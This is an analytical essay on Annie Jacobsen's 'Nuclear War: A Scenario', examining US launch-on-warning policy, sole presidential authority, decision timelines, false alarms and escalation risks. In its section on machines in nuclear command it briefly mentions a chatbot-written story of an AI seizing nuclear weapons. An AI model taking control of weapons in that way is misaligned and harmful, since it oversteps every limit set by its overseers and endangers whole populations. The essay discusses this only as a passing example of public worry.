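# Annie Jacobsen on launch on warning, sole presidential authority and the minutes to decide on nuclear war

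## Jacobsen's argument and the nuclear policies behind it

Annie Jacobsen is an American journalist who writes about US military and intelligence agencies. *The Pentagon's Brain*, her history of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize in history. Her 2024 book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* follows an imagined nuclear war from the first missile launch to the famine afterwards. She argues that US policy gives one person, the president, about six minutes to decide whether to answer a reported attack with nuclear weapons, and that the decision would almost certainly end in general nuclear war, an all-out exchange between the largest arsenals.

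Jacobsen got the idea for the book during Donald Trump's first term, when he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". In *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War: A Scenario'* (Mechanic, 2024), she said she had watched senior officers of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, the military command that carries out a presidential nuclear order) speak freely on television about the dangers, and began to wonder what would happen if deterrence failed.

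Jacobsen names 47 interviewees, including two former secretaries of defense, William Perry and Leon Panetta; a former STRATCOM commander, General Robert Kehler; and Richard Garwin, who designed the first thermonuclear bomb. Everyone on the list who held a post in nuclear command had since left it. The total makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the list also includes an archaeologist, several journalists and at least one weapons engineer whom she had interviewed for earlier books. She relies on a handful of people, especially Perry and Panetta, for what a president would actually do. *How Annie Jacobsen mapped out 'Nuclear War: A Scenario'* (Slayton, 2024) reports that she filled gaps with declassified documents and memoirs. No former president has described the task of deciding on a nuclear launch to her on the record, and she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she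 would welcome one who did, even to prove her wrong.

In the book's scenario, North Korea fires nuclear missiles at Washington and at a power plant in California, without warning and for no known reason. US interceptors miss. The president orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads, carried by land-based missiles whose path crosses Russia. Russia mistakes them for an attack on itself and launches about 1,000 warheads, and the United States fires all its remaining nuclear weapons at Russia. Smoke from the burning cities then blocks the sun, and some five billion people die. Jacobsen chose North Korea because Garwin had told her he most feared a single "nihilistic madman" with a nuclear arsenal.

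### Deterrence and the weapons behind it

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that no attacker would accept. The threat is empty if a surprise attack could destroy the weapons meant to carry it out. Nuclear states therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The United States divides its long-range weapons among three kinds of delivery system, known as the "triad". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces gives the current numbers. On land there are 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each with one warhead, spread over 450 silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. At sea there are 14 submarines with 20 missiles each; under the last arms treaty they carried a total of around 1,000 warheads, with two boats usually in overhaul. The Air Force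 also has 20 B-2 and 74 B-52H bombers, though not all of them have a nuclear role. Bombers take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Jacobsen's 2024 figure of 400 silo missiles is still correct. Her total of 1,770 deployed warheads was always higher than the official count, which was 1,419 in March 2023. Part of the gap exists because New START, the treaty that capped the US and Russian long-range arsenals, counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry up to 20. The treaty expired in February 2026, and some US experts now debate whether to load more warheads onto existing missiles.

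Submarines provide most of the second-strike capability because an enemy cannot find them. Vice Admiral Michael Connor, a former commander of the US submarine force, told Jacobsen that it is easier to find a grapefruit-sized object in space than a submarine under the sea.

Early warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine almost immediately. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts then track the missile in flight, giving a second reading based on different physics. The data go to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Early warning is part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications that bring warnings to the president and carry orders to the weapons. A second *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that nuclear command and control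 is made up of 250 separate systems.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack and before its warheads land. In an article for Penguin (2024), Jacobsen presents it as a rule that the president will launch if a satellite reports an attack and a radar confirms it. She cites Perry, who told her, "This is policy. We do not wait." Official documents usually use the term "launch under attack" and treat it as an option open to the president. The section "Whether a warning leads almost automatically to nuclear war" covers this dispute.

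There are two reasons for launch on warning. Silos do not move and their locations are public, so a large attack could destroy most of the missiles in the ground. Planners call this "use them or lose them". The policy is also meant to deter an attack, because an enemy who expects the silos to be empty by the time its warheads arrive has less to gain from striking first.

The submarines greatly weaken the first reason. If the United States lost every silo, it would lose about 400 warheads and still have the larger number at sea. In *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*, a review of the book for the Arms Control Association, Collina (2024) concludes that the silo missiles create the pressure to hurry and that Washington should retire them. But an attack might also damage the command system, and the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, considers that more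 important than damage to the weapons. A surviving submarine still needs an order, and an attack on Washington could kill the person who gives it or cut the lines that carry it. The military keeps airborne command posts that can pass on a president's order in that case, but someone with the president's authority still has to give one.

Collina also notes that the president in the book's scenario orders the strike only after the first warhead has exploded in California. Strictly speaking, the strike is therefore not a launch on warning, although advisers hurry the president much as they would if it were.

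### Sole authority

The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The Congressional Research Service attributes this power to the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. The secretary of defense and the generals may advise the president, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must obey only legal orders, and the law of armed conflict requires that a strike be necessary, proportionate and aimed at military targets. However, the Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal.

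The president's sole authority has a basis in statute as well as in the Constitution. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites 42 U.S.C. § 2121(b), which lets the president have weapons delivered to the military for such use as he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". Congress can amend that statute, but the Congressional Research Service's *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* explains that it is unsettled whether Congress can also restrict a commander in chief's control over weapons already in the arsenal. Proposals to limit sole authority run into that question.

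In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*, Jacobsen says the president has sole authority because a nuclear war would unfold so fast that only one person could be in charge of it. People do defend the arrangement this way today, but it is doubtful that speed was the original reason. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces sole authority to a wish to stop nuclear weapons from being used at all. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. The Army chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Harry Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948 he refused to hand the bombs to the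 military, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. That September the National Security Council, the president's committee on defense and foreign policy, adopted NSC-30, a paper that put the decision in the president's hands.

In 1948 the United States did not need to make nuclear decisions quickly. The Soviet Union had no bomb until the following year, and in the late 1940s the US bomber force planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. When speed became a concern in the 1950s, presidents first responded by delegating some of their authority. Dwight Eisenhower issued instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968 standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during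 an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut these orders back, and his successors withdrew the remaining advance permissions. By then better warning and communications had made it practical to wait for the president. The need for speed is at least as good a reason for delegation as for a single decision-maker, but Washington tried delegation and came to think it too dangerous.

Jacobsen also gives a more specific origin story for the "Football", the briefcase of war plans and communications equipment that a military aide carries near the president. In an excerpt adapted for Time, she draws on a paper that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory declassified at her request. In December 1959 the physicist Harold Agnew visited a NATO air base and found armed nuclear bombers guarded by one American private with eight rounds in his rifle. He and an engineer then designed a coded lock for the bombs. John F. Kennedy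 ordered its use, and according to Jacobsen the Football followed from the need to get codes and orders from the president to the forces. The paper is good evidence about the locks, but the briefcase is older. *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, from the Arms Control Association, reproduces a photograph of an early version beside Eisenhower in July 1957. Jacobsen also writes that the war plan of December 1960 first gave the president control of the arsenal, but NSC-30 had reserved the decision to him twelve years earlier. Agnew, like Truman, was worried about unauthorized use, and he was not trying to make a launch faster.

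Sole authority covers both retaliation and first use. In the first case, sensors indicate an attack and the president must decide whether to retaliate while missiles are in the air, which the political scientist Peter Feaver describes as the military waking up the president. In the second, the president wakes up the military and orders a first strike. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to doing so beyond the law of armed conflict. Knight-Boyle sees considerable legal ambiguity when Congress has not declared war.

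Jacobsen's argument about the six-minute window applies only to retaliation. If a president ordered a first strike, advisers and lawyers would have time to object. Kehler, one of her principal sources, told Knight-Boyle that a president who starts a nuclear war out of nowhere is "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". He is relying on how he expects people to behave, since no rule gives advisers or lawyers a veto. Jacobsen sometimes conflates the two cases, as when she says that a president can simply start a nuclear war.

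### The argument in six steps

Jacobsen tells her case as a story. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. **A warning starts a clock.** Satellites detect a launch within seconds, radars confirm it some minutes later, and the president then has about six minutes to choose a response.
2. **One person decides.** The president needs nobody's agreement, and there is no time for a real discussion.
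3. **That person is unprepared and under pressure to strike.** Panetta told her that presidents almost seem not to want to know about nuclear war. She adds that military advisers may engage in "jamming the president", pushing for a large and immediate counterattack.
4. **Retaliation follows, and it is bigger than the attack.** Her sources expected a single North Korean missile to draw some 80 warheads in reply.
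5. **Another nuclear power misreads the retaliation.** US ICBMs bound for North Korea must cross Russia, whose warning satellites can mistake sunlight or clouds for a launch.
6. **General nuclear war results.** Here she relies on Proud Prophet, a Pentagon war game of 1983. One participant, the Yale professor Paul Bracken, has written that it ended in catastrophe however the war began.

"The minutes between a missile launch and a president's order" covers premises 1 and 3, including the source of the six-minute figure. "Whether a warning leads almost automatically to nuclear war" covers premises 4 to 6. The legal half of premise 2 is secure, and "Reforms Jacobsen supports and others she discusses" covers attempts to change it.

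Some of the premises, such as missile flight times and the law, are matters of record. Others are predictions about what a president, a Russian general or a STRATCOM commander would do when facing choices that nobody has yet faced, and the conclusion depends on several of these predictions coming true in a row. If retaliation, misreading and escalation to general war each had a four in five chance, given the step before, a warning would end in general war about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That would be an appalling risk, but it is well short of "almost certainly", which would require all three steps to be close to inevitable.

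## The minutes between a missile launch and a president's order

Jacobsen's six-minute window is the time left after all the other steps between an enemy launch and an American reply. The public evidence on those steps is fairly good. Much of it comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. Jacobsen also draws on his work.

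### From launch to order

Warning satellites 22,000 miles up detect a launch within about a second. In The Diary of a CEO's *Nuclear War Expert* (2024), a podcast interview, Jacobsen said analysts need about 100 seconds to tell roughly where the missile is going. The satellites lose track of it when its engine burns out, about five minutes into the flight. A radar in Alaska cannot detect a North Korean missile until it comes over the horizon, eight or nine minutes after launch, so by her account the command centers rely on a prediction for a few minutes.

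Meanwhile, crews in Colorado and Nebraska judge whether the attack is real. They have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary answer, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required from a Pentagon-funded research center, describes the checks on that answer. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, satellite and radar readings must match, and officials compare what they know on a conference call.

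The president may hear of the attack before radar confirms it. According to Blair, STRATCOM tries to start the procedure early, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. The president's advisers may not be on the call. In exercises and real alerts in the decade before 2018, it often failed to reach them in time, and occasionally only the president and the head of STRATCOM were on the line.

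A military aide then opens the Football and takes out the "Black Book", a list of strike options. One former aide compared it to a menu from the diner chain Denny's. Ted Postol, an MIT professor who knows its contents, told Jacobsen he feared that a president would hardly know what he was authorizing. The book was made simple partly on purpose. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) recounts that Jimmy Carter asked for cartoon-like illustrations. The president can ask questions of STRATCOM's staff, including a weather officer who estimates how many people the fallout will kill.

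The president proves his identity in seconds by reading a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to an officer in the Pentagon. Jacobsen says the order then goes to the commander of STRATCOM, who passes it to the forces. Blair says the Pentagon war room normally sends the order straight to the launch crews within a couple of minutes, and STRATCOM receives it at the same time. If he is right, the STRATCOM commander could try to talk a president out of a strike beforehand but almost certainly could not stop the order once it had gone out.

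The message is shorter than a tweet. It gives the war plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the weapons and another that must match one in the crew's safe. A silo crew needs little more than a minute to finish its checklist, and all 400 missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarines need about 15 minutes, mostly because of the missiles' gyroscopes, which Blair says take 12 minutes to spin up. Jacobsen guesses that the delay has to do with a submarine's depth and position, and depth does play a part.

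### When six minutes follows

Jacobsen found the flight time of a Soviet ICBM in the papers of Herb York, DARPA's first chief scientist. The engine burns for 300 seconds, the warhead coasts through space for 1,200 and the final descent takes 100. The total flight time to the East Coast is 1,600 seconds, or 26 minutes 40 seconds. She asked officials whether newer technology had changed the number and got no answer. She uses it for today's missiles, which is reasonable because gravity governs most of the flight. Postol calculated 33 minutes for a missile from North Korea. A missile from a submarine a couple of hundred miles offshore would take under ten minutes.

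The time left for a decision is what remains after confirmation, the shortest presidential briefing that Blair mentions (30 seconds) and the five minutes needed to launch the silo missiles. Radar confirmation of an ICBM takes about nine minutes. Radar can detect a missile fired from nearby much sooner, so Blair's three-minute assessment is the better figure for that case.

| Attack | Flight time | Confirmation | Briefing and launch | Left for a decision |
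|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean ICBM | 33:00 | 9:00 | 5:30 | 18:30 |
| Russian ICBM | 26:40 | 9:00 | 5:30 | 12:10 |
| Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | 15:00 | 3:00 | 5:30 | 6:30 |
| Submarine missile, 10-minute flight | 10:00 | 3:00 | 5:30 | 1:30 |

Only a submarine attack with a 15-minute flight time, Blair's figure for submarines stationed well forward, leaves the president about six minutes to decide. A Russian ICBM leaves twice as long and a North Korean one three times as long. A submarine close to the coast leaves almost no time.

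These are upper limits. Someone has to find the president, the briefing may run long, and planners would want the last missile to leave its silo some time before the first warhead lands. Published estimates therefore vary a good deal. NTI, a Washington nuclear security group, allows 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide in an attack by 100 Russian ICBMs. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best.

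These deadlines all assume that the president wants to save the silo missiles, but in Jacobsen's scenario nothing is aimed at the silos. Chambers and colleagues argue that even if an enemy did target a few silos, there would be "scant pressure" to fire the missiles in them, since hundreds of others would survive. They also write that a president can take as long as he or she needs. The president does have that authority, but they concede that a massive strike on the silos would leave only minutes. In Jacobsen's scenario, the president has to decide before the attack kills him or her or cuts the links to the forces. Moving the president or handing over to a successor can allow more time.

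Her own timings support this. As Collina lists them, the president learns of the launch at 3 minutes 15 seconds, interceptors miss at nine minutes, and the president gives the order at 23 minutes, after the detonation in California. The fictional president therefore takes almost 20 minutes. The United States loses no ability to retaliate in that time, and the warhead is still ten minutes from Washington.

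### Reagan's six minutes

Jacobsen tells interviewers that the six-minute figure comes from Ronald Reagan's memoirs. The sentence she has in mind begins, "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope", as quoted in the bookseller Indigo's description of *The Six Minute War*, a history of the period. The description also mentions Soviet submarines off Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, that could destroy the White House in six minutes. Blair likewise takes the figure in the memoir to be the flight time of missiles from submarines off the coast.

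So Reagan's six minutes were the whole interval between launch and impact. By the arithmetic above, an attack that fast would leave no time for a decision, and Blair thought it could destroy Washington before anyone had told the president. Jacobsen starts the six minutes after the president has been briefed, and applies them to a missile that flies for 33 minutes.

Jacobsen also quotes Reagan loosely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she says he asked how anyone could decide to launch on the basis of a blip, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast she says he called six minutes "an irrational amount of time". "Blip" is Reagan's word, but "irrational" is her paraphrase of his next question, which was how anyone could apply reason at such a moment. She did warn the 80,000 Hours audience that she was giving the gist and that other people have reported other numbers.

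Blair is a better source for her claim. He wrote in 2018 that in some high-threat situations a president may get a 30-second briefing and then be pressed to "deliberate and decide" in six minutes or less. A passage from Jacobsen's book, quoted in New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*, gives the president six minutes "to deliberate and decide", almost the same wording. On that evidence, six minutes is a fair description of how the military rehearses the worst cases, but not of the time available in every attack. In the attack she chose to write about, the president would have much longer.

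### How well presidents prepare

A president who already knew the options could do more in six minutes than one seeing them for the first time. Perry told Jacobsen that nearly all presidents since Kennedy had been "entirely under-informed" about how to wage nuclear war, a remark she discusses with Letman in *No Time for Nuclear War*. Panetta said that when he was Bill Clinton's chief of staff, Clinton was too busy with other things and never really wanted to take up the subject. Panetta fully appreciated how serious it was only after he became secretary of defense. Jacobsen adds that Reagan once wrongly said at a press conference that submarine-launched missiles could be recalled.

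These are the impressions of two men who served under a few presidents, but the record of exercises supports them. On 6 October 1977 Carter and his senior officials dialed into a secret "Missile Attack Conference" and responded to a simulated surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, identifies it as the first such drill to involve a president, and its editor thinks Carter probably authorized a retaliatory launch during the drill. Dan Karbler, a retired lieutenant general, believes Reagan was the last president to join an exercise. He may be wrong, since secrecy would hide any later ones. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for example, ordered the military to destroy its records of the 1977 drill.

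The advisers are not much better prepared. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to be on the call had minimal exposure to the process. They did see some progress in the scripts for these calls, which had become more conversational, and in training, which focused less on an all-out attack.

### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. In Jacobsen's account, William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had the night watch when someone put a VHS training tape into a machine in the bunker under the Pentagon. She says he was about to tell the president to prepare to launch when he learned of the mistake.

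Perry told it differently in a radio interview carried by KUCB (2018). He too blamed a training tape, but he credited the watch officer, who "dug deeply" instead of calling the president. He remembered 200 missiles, but the declassified record has 1,400, according to the National Security Archive. Perry said he was involved in two false alarms, and he may have combined them in memory, because the screens showed about 200 missiles during another alarm, in June 1980. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* traces that alarm to a faulty computer chip.

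The error also began somewhere other than where Jacobsen places it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician loaded the tape into a computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning. Blair says someone had left the tape in a backup computer, which started up when the main ones needed maintenance and sent the false data to every major command center. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives routine testing of an overworked computer system as the apparent cause.

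Even the date of the best-known detail is uncertain. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack, and Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the report was false. The Archive dates this to November 1979 and the Arms Control Association to June 1980. In all the accounts, nobody told Carter that he had to decide.

Bomber and missile crews went on alert. Eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, which is about when radar confirmation comes in Jacobsen's timeline. The alarm ended after a check of the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. A critic writing for Warrior Maven cites a 1980 Senate inquiry and calls the talk of near misses greatly exaggerated. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter in a memo reported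 by Time that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

The two-sensor rule worked, which is good evidence against the idea that one faulty computer could start a war. But "no chance" is harder to accept when the command responsible for the assessment got it wrong for a time. Blair also notes that no Cold War false alarm reached a president, whereas by 2018 the growing number of missile tests in Asia had led officials to notify presidents of ambiguous threats several times.

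Jacobsen believes that Russia's warning system is much worse. She says that sunlight or clouds can fool its Tundra satellites, and that Pavel Podvig, a leading specialist on Russian nuclear forces, acknowledged serious flaws to her. Sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, but that involved an older generation of satellites. Her evidence about Tundra is Podvig's remark, and she does not say how often the newer satellites make this mistake. Russia can also check a satellite warning against its ground radars.

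The other famous Russian case is less certain than people usually assume. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm, and Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had opened his nuclear briefcase. A Russian general who was on duty told Blair that the alarm had ended before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin later re-enacted the scene to look tough.

### Machines that detect, advise and launch

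Computers already do much of the detecting by turning satellite and radar signals into tracks on a screen. In 1979 they displayed a fictional attack as if it were real.

They do less of the advising, though that is changing. In 2019 the Air Force was leading work on a visual display of the state of an attack for a president and his advisers. In the most urgent cases, they would have to rely on a voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues welcomed the tool as a way to understand the situation faster.

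Machines that could launch missiles are rarer. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. In the United States, people must start a launch, but a timer can complete it. By Blair's account in 2014, if enemy warheads have destroyed four of a squadron's five crews and the remaining two-person crew turns its keys, all 50 of the squadron's missiles will launch after at least half an hour. He also describes a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s that found hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for the silos, because the missiles might be destroyed during the delay.

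Jacobsen has said little about AI in nuclear command. When asked about it on The Diary of a CEO, she mostly told the history of military computing. The host described a ChatGPT story in which an AI seizes nuclear weapons, and she suggested that the chatbot had got it from the *Terminator* films. She said that the communications systems are too secret for her to know much about, but that the missiles are reassuringly analog, since those on submarines steer mainly by the stars. She doubted that they would stay that way forever. Star navigation makes a missile hard to hijack in flight, but it doesn't protect against a false warning, which is the danger in most of her argument.

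AI could give a president more time only by speeding up the steps that consist of handling information. If it did Blair's three-minute assessment and 30-second briefing instantly, the president would have three and a half more minutes to decide in a submarine attack. In an ICBM attack, the president would gain only the 30 seconds, because the missile still has to come over the radar's horizon. New sensors that could follow a missile after its engine burns out would help more.

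Spotting preparations before a launch would bring a larger gain, because it could give a president hours to decide. Chambers and colleagues recommend it, and it involves the sort of pattern-finding that AI does well. But Blair pointed out that starting the procedure earlier means being less certain about the threat, so a president would face more alarms and more of them would be false.

The 1979 case illustrates the risk to judgment. The training data was designed to look real. A program that read only the processed data would have had no more evidence of an error than the people at the screens, and it would have produced a clear, confident summary sooner. The alarm ended because people checked the sensors separately. AI could help if it ran that kind of check independently and reported disagreements. Replacing the check with a single AI assessment would give the president another minute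 or two but remove the main safeguard.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification. It covered only the decision itself, so both countries remain free to automate the warnings and advice that a president would rely on to make it.

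## Whether a warning leads almost automatically to nuclear war

The first step from a warning to general war is a president's order to strike, and Jacobsen thinks US policy determines in advance that the president will give it.

### A rule or an option

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jacobsen says that the United States "will not wait to absorb a nuclear attack". Her source is William Perry, who she told 80,000 Hours had said to her, "Once we know a missile is coming, we prepare to launch. Period." But preparing to launch is not the same as launching, and Perry left office in 1997, well before the current guidance.

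That guidance has moved away from launch on warning. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of "launch under attack" in its planning because, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), the chance of a surprise attack that disarmed the United States was "exceedingly remote". Obama kept the capability, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* quotes the Pentagon's fuller report, under which the forces would retain the ability to launch under attack "if directed", so a president may order such a launch or decline to.

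The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says the United States can launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", because it has arranged its forces to survive a first strike. The review also promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which rules out a literally automatic launch. The department's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) repeats both points and tells planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack.

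The second Trump administration has not published a replacement. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. He is leading a less formal strategy review instead. By law, the president must report to Congress at least 60 days before putting a changed strategy into effect (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2021).

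Peter Huessy, a nuclear weapons analyst, objects in Warrior Maven that Jacobsen's story depends on an "automatic" launch-on-warning strategy. The documents support his objection, and Chambers and colleagues also found that even after warning of a large attack, using nuclear weapons is possible but "not prescribed as the default option".

Jacobsen's general answer to such critics, whom she calls "pundits with PhDs", is that it matters far more that launch on warning exists as a fundamental concept and that STRATCOM and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would probably push for it. She thereby concedes that it isn't a rule, but she has a point. Officials write public policy partly for foreign governments, and Blair regarded the official story of deterrence through survivable forces as one "for public consumption". The Congressional Research Service notes that a Cold War president could have delayed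 a response, yet some analysts believe that launch under attack was the preeminent option and that the command system was designed for it. The silo missiles are still on alert every day. Launch on warning is best described as an option that the military keeps ready at great expense, and the president decides whether to use it.

### What the president would choose

Jacobsen says that "jamming the president" comes from historical papers on nuclear command and control. The more dovish officials feared that military advisers would argue only about which targets to strike. Perry told her that he might now have a crisis of conscience and advise differently, but he knew he was speaking as an older, retired man. There is no record of jamming happening, and Jacobsen told Fridman that nobody has ever seen it tested.

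The advisers would have a serious argument, though. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Obama on nuclear policy, explained to Jacobsen the requirement for "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's remaining weapons before they can be used. The reasoning is that nobody sane would start a nuclear war with a single missile, so more must be coming, and any launcher the United States destroys now cannot be used against an American city later.

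Chambers and colleagues consider North Korea the most likely target of such a strike, because its arsenal is fairly small and its mobile launchers could scatter and become harder to find. So many Russian and Chinese weapons would survive a large strike that the risks of attacking either country this way would probably outweigh the benefits. In Jacobsen's scenario, then, limiting damage is a better reason to act quickly than saving the silos. But a strike can limit damage only if the United States knows where the launchers are, and the first missile in the book comes from one that is hard to find.

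Colby's Pentagon review will give damage limitation less emphasis, according to an NBC News report relayed by the Arms Control Association (2026). Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the United States would still keep such capabilities against Russia or China and was only putting off the problem of fighting both at once. Even if both accounts are right, an adviser could still make the argument about North Korea.

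In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Jacobsen how likely the United States would be to launch everything back if Russia or China launched a full-scale attack by mistake. "I think the probability is certain", she said, citing her interviews with people who had once had the power to make it happen. Cowen first estimated about 50 percent, then settled on 60 to 70. He suspected that officials would not want to tell an outsider that they might fail to do their job.

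This is a good objection to her method. Retired officials can describe what the system expects of a president, but their accounts are weak evidence of what a particular president would do with minutes to live. Cowen's figure is also a guess. When he challenged Jacobsen's figure, she did not defend it and instead talked about the madness of having such arsenals at all.

Their example also differs from the attack in her book. A full-scale attack would threaten the silos, which adds pressure to launch, but by then retaliation could save very little. One or two North Korean missiles would barely reduce the American ability to retaliate, so the pressure to launch comes from the threat to Washington and the fear of more missiles.

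Some kind of retaliation is still very likely. The US Department of Defense warned in 2022 that any North Korean nuclear attack "will result in the end of that regime". It did not say whether the response would be nuclear or how soon it would come. Chambers and colleagues expect that after a limited nuclear attack in a regional war, the pressure to respond would build over hours or a few days, and that a conventional response might be enough. A president who had just lost part of California would face far more pressure, but could still choose when and how to strike.

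Jacobsen's plot also depends on the missile defenses failing. The United States has 44 interceptors, which hit their targets in about half of their tests, and in the book it fires four at the missile heading for Washington. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, all four would miss about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The real chance of all four missing is higher, because the crews know when a test is coming and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. Cowen guessed that the chance of stopping a single missile was 20 percent. Jacobsen would not give a number, but said that several former NORAD commanders had not disputed her version.

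### Whether anyone would refuse

Jacobsen asked Glen McDuff, a weapons engineer and former historian at Los Alamos's classified museum, whether the commander of STRATCOM might defy a launch order. "Annie, you have a better chance winning Powerball," he said. She agrees that nobody reaches that post without a habit of following orders, and points out that the 150,000 people under the commander rehearse for nuclear war. But she allows for an exception if the commander thinks the president is behaving unreliably.

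Former and serving commanders have sounded less compliant. In November 2017 General Robert Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the military does not have to follow an illegal order, although he could not say exactly what would happen after a refusal. Later that month General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, said at a security conference in Halifax that he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and that they would then work out a legal one.

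These statements are compatible with McDuff's, because he was talking about disobedience in general and the generals were talking about illegal orders. An order to retaliate against a real nuclear attack would rarely be plainly illegal, though the size of the retaliation might be. STRATCOM legal papers published by the Nautilus Institute accept that a nuclear strike must be aimed at a military objective and be proportionate. Dozens of warheads on North Korea could spread fallout over South Korea, Japan and China, which would give a lawyer ample grounds to object. Hyten's answer suggests the result would be a smaller strike. If Blair was right that the Pentagon sends the order directly to the launch crews, an objection would have to come before the president gave it. Jacobsen is probably right that refusal would not stop a retaliatory strike.

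### Eighty warheads and the route over Russia

Hyten once described a much smaller response than the one in the book. As Jacobsen retells it, he said the United States would launch one nuclear missile if North Korea launched one, and two if it launched two. She is unsure of the date, placing it in the "fire and fury" period in one interview and during the pandemic in another.

Jacobsen believes the real number would be about 80 warheads, aimed at command facilities in North Korea. She cites national security advisers who know the process, as well as a monograph by Blair. The purpose would be to "escalate to deescalate", that is, to hit North Korea so hard that it stops. Hyten was publicly threatening an adversary, so his remark is weak evidence about the war plans. Blair's figure is plausible, but it is an estimate of what planners might recommend, and a president could pick something smaller.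 The 2024 guidance also requires every plan for answering a limited attack to include a way of managing escalation.

Jacobsen's argument depends more on the warheads' route than on their number. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told her that Minuteman missiles do not have the range to reach North Korea without flying over Russia. She checked this with Leon Panetta, who agreed and called it a major problem. According to the STRATCOM papers, a missile in space needs no permission to pass over another country, but that would do little to reassure a Russian officer watching it approach.

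The president could choose a strike that doesn't cross Russia. Michael Ard, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the book for the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, counts 50 Minuteman missiles in the American strike. Each carries one warhead, so the other 32 of the strike's 82 warheads must be delivered some other way. A single submarine could probably deliver all 82, since the 12 submarines not in overhaul carry about 1,000 warheads, or roughly 83 each. A submarine in the Pacific can fire toward Korea without its missiles crossing Russia. Bombers can avoid Russia too, and they would give Moscow hours to work out where they were going.

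According to Huessy, Jacobsen answers that submarines cannot launch within the six-minute window. But in her scenario, the United States would lose no missiles by waiting the extra minutes. If it used submarines, Russia would not see 50 missiles rising from the American Midwest and heading north. Some danger would remain, because North Korea borders Russia and Russian radars might still detect warheads coming down nearby.

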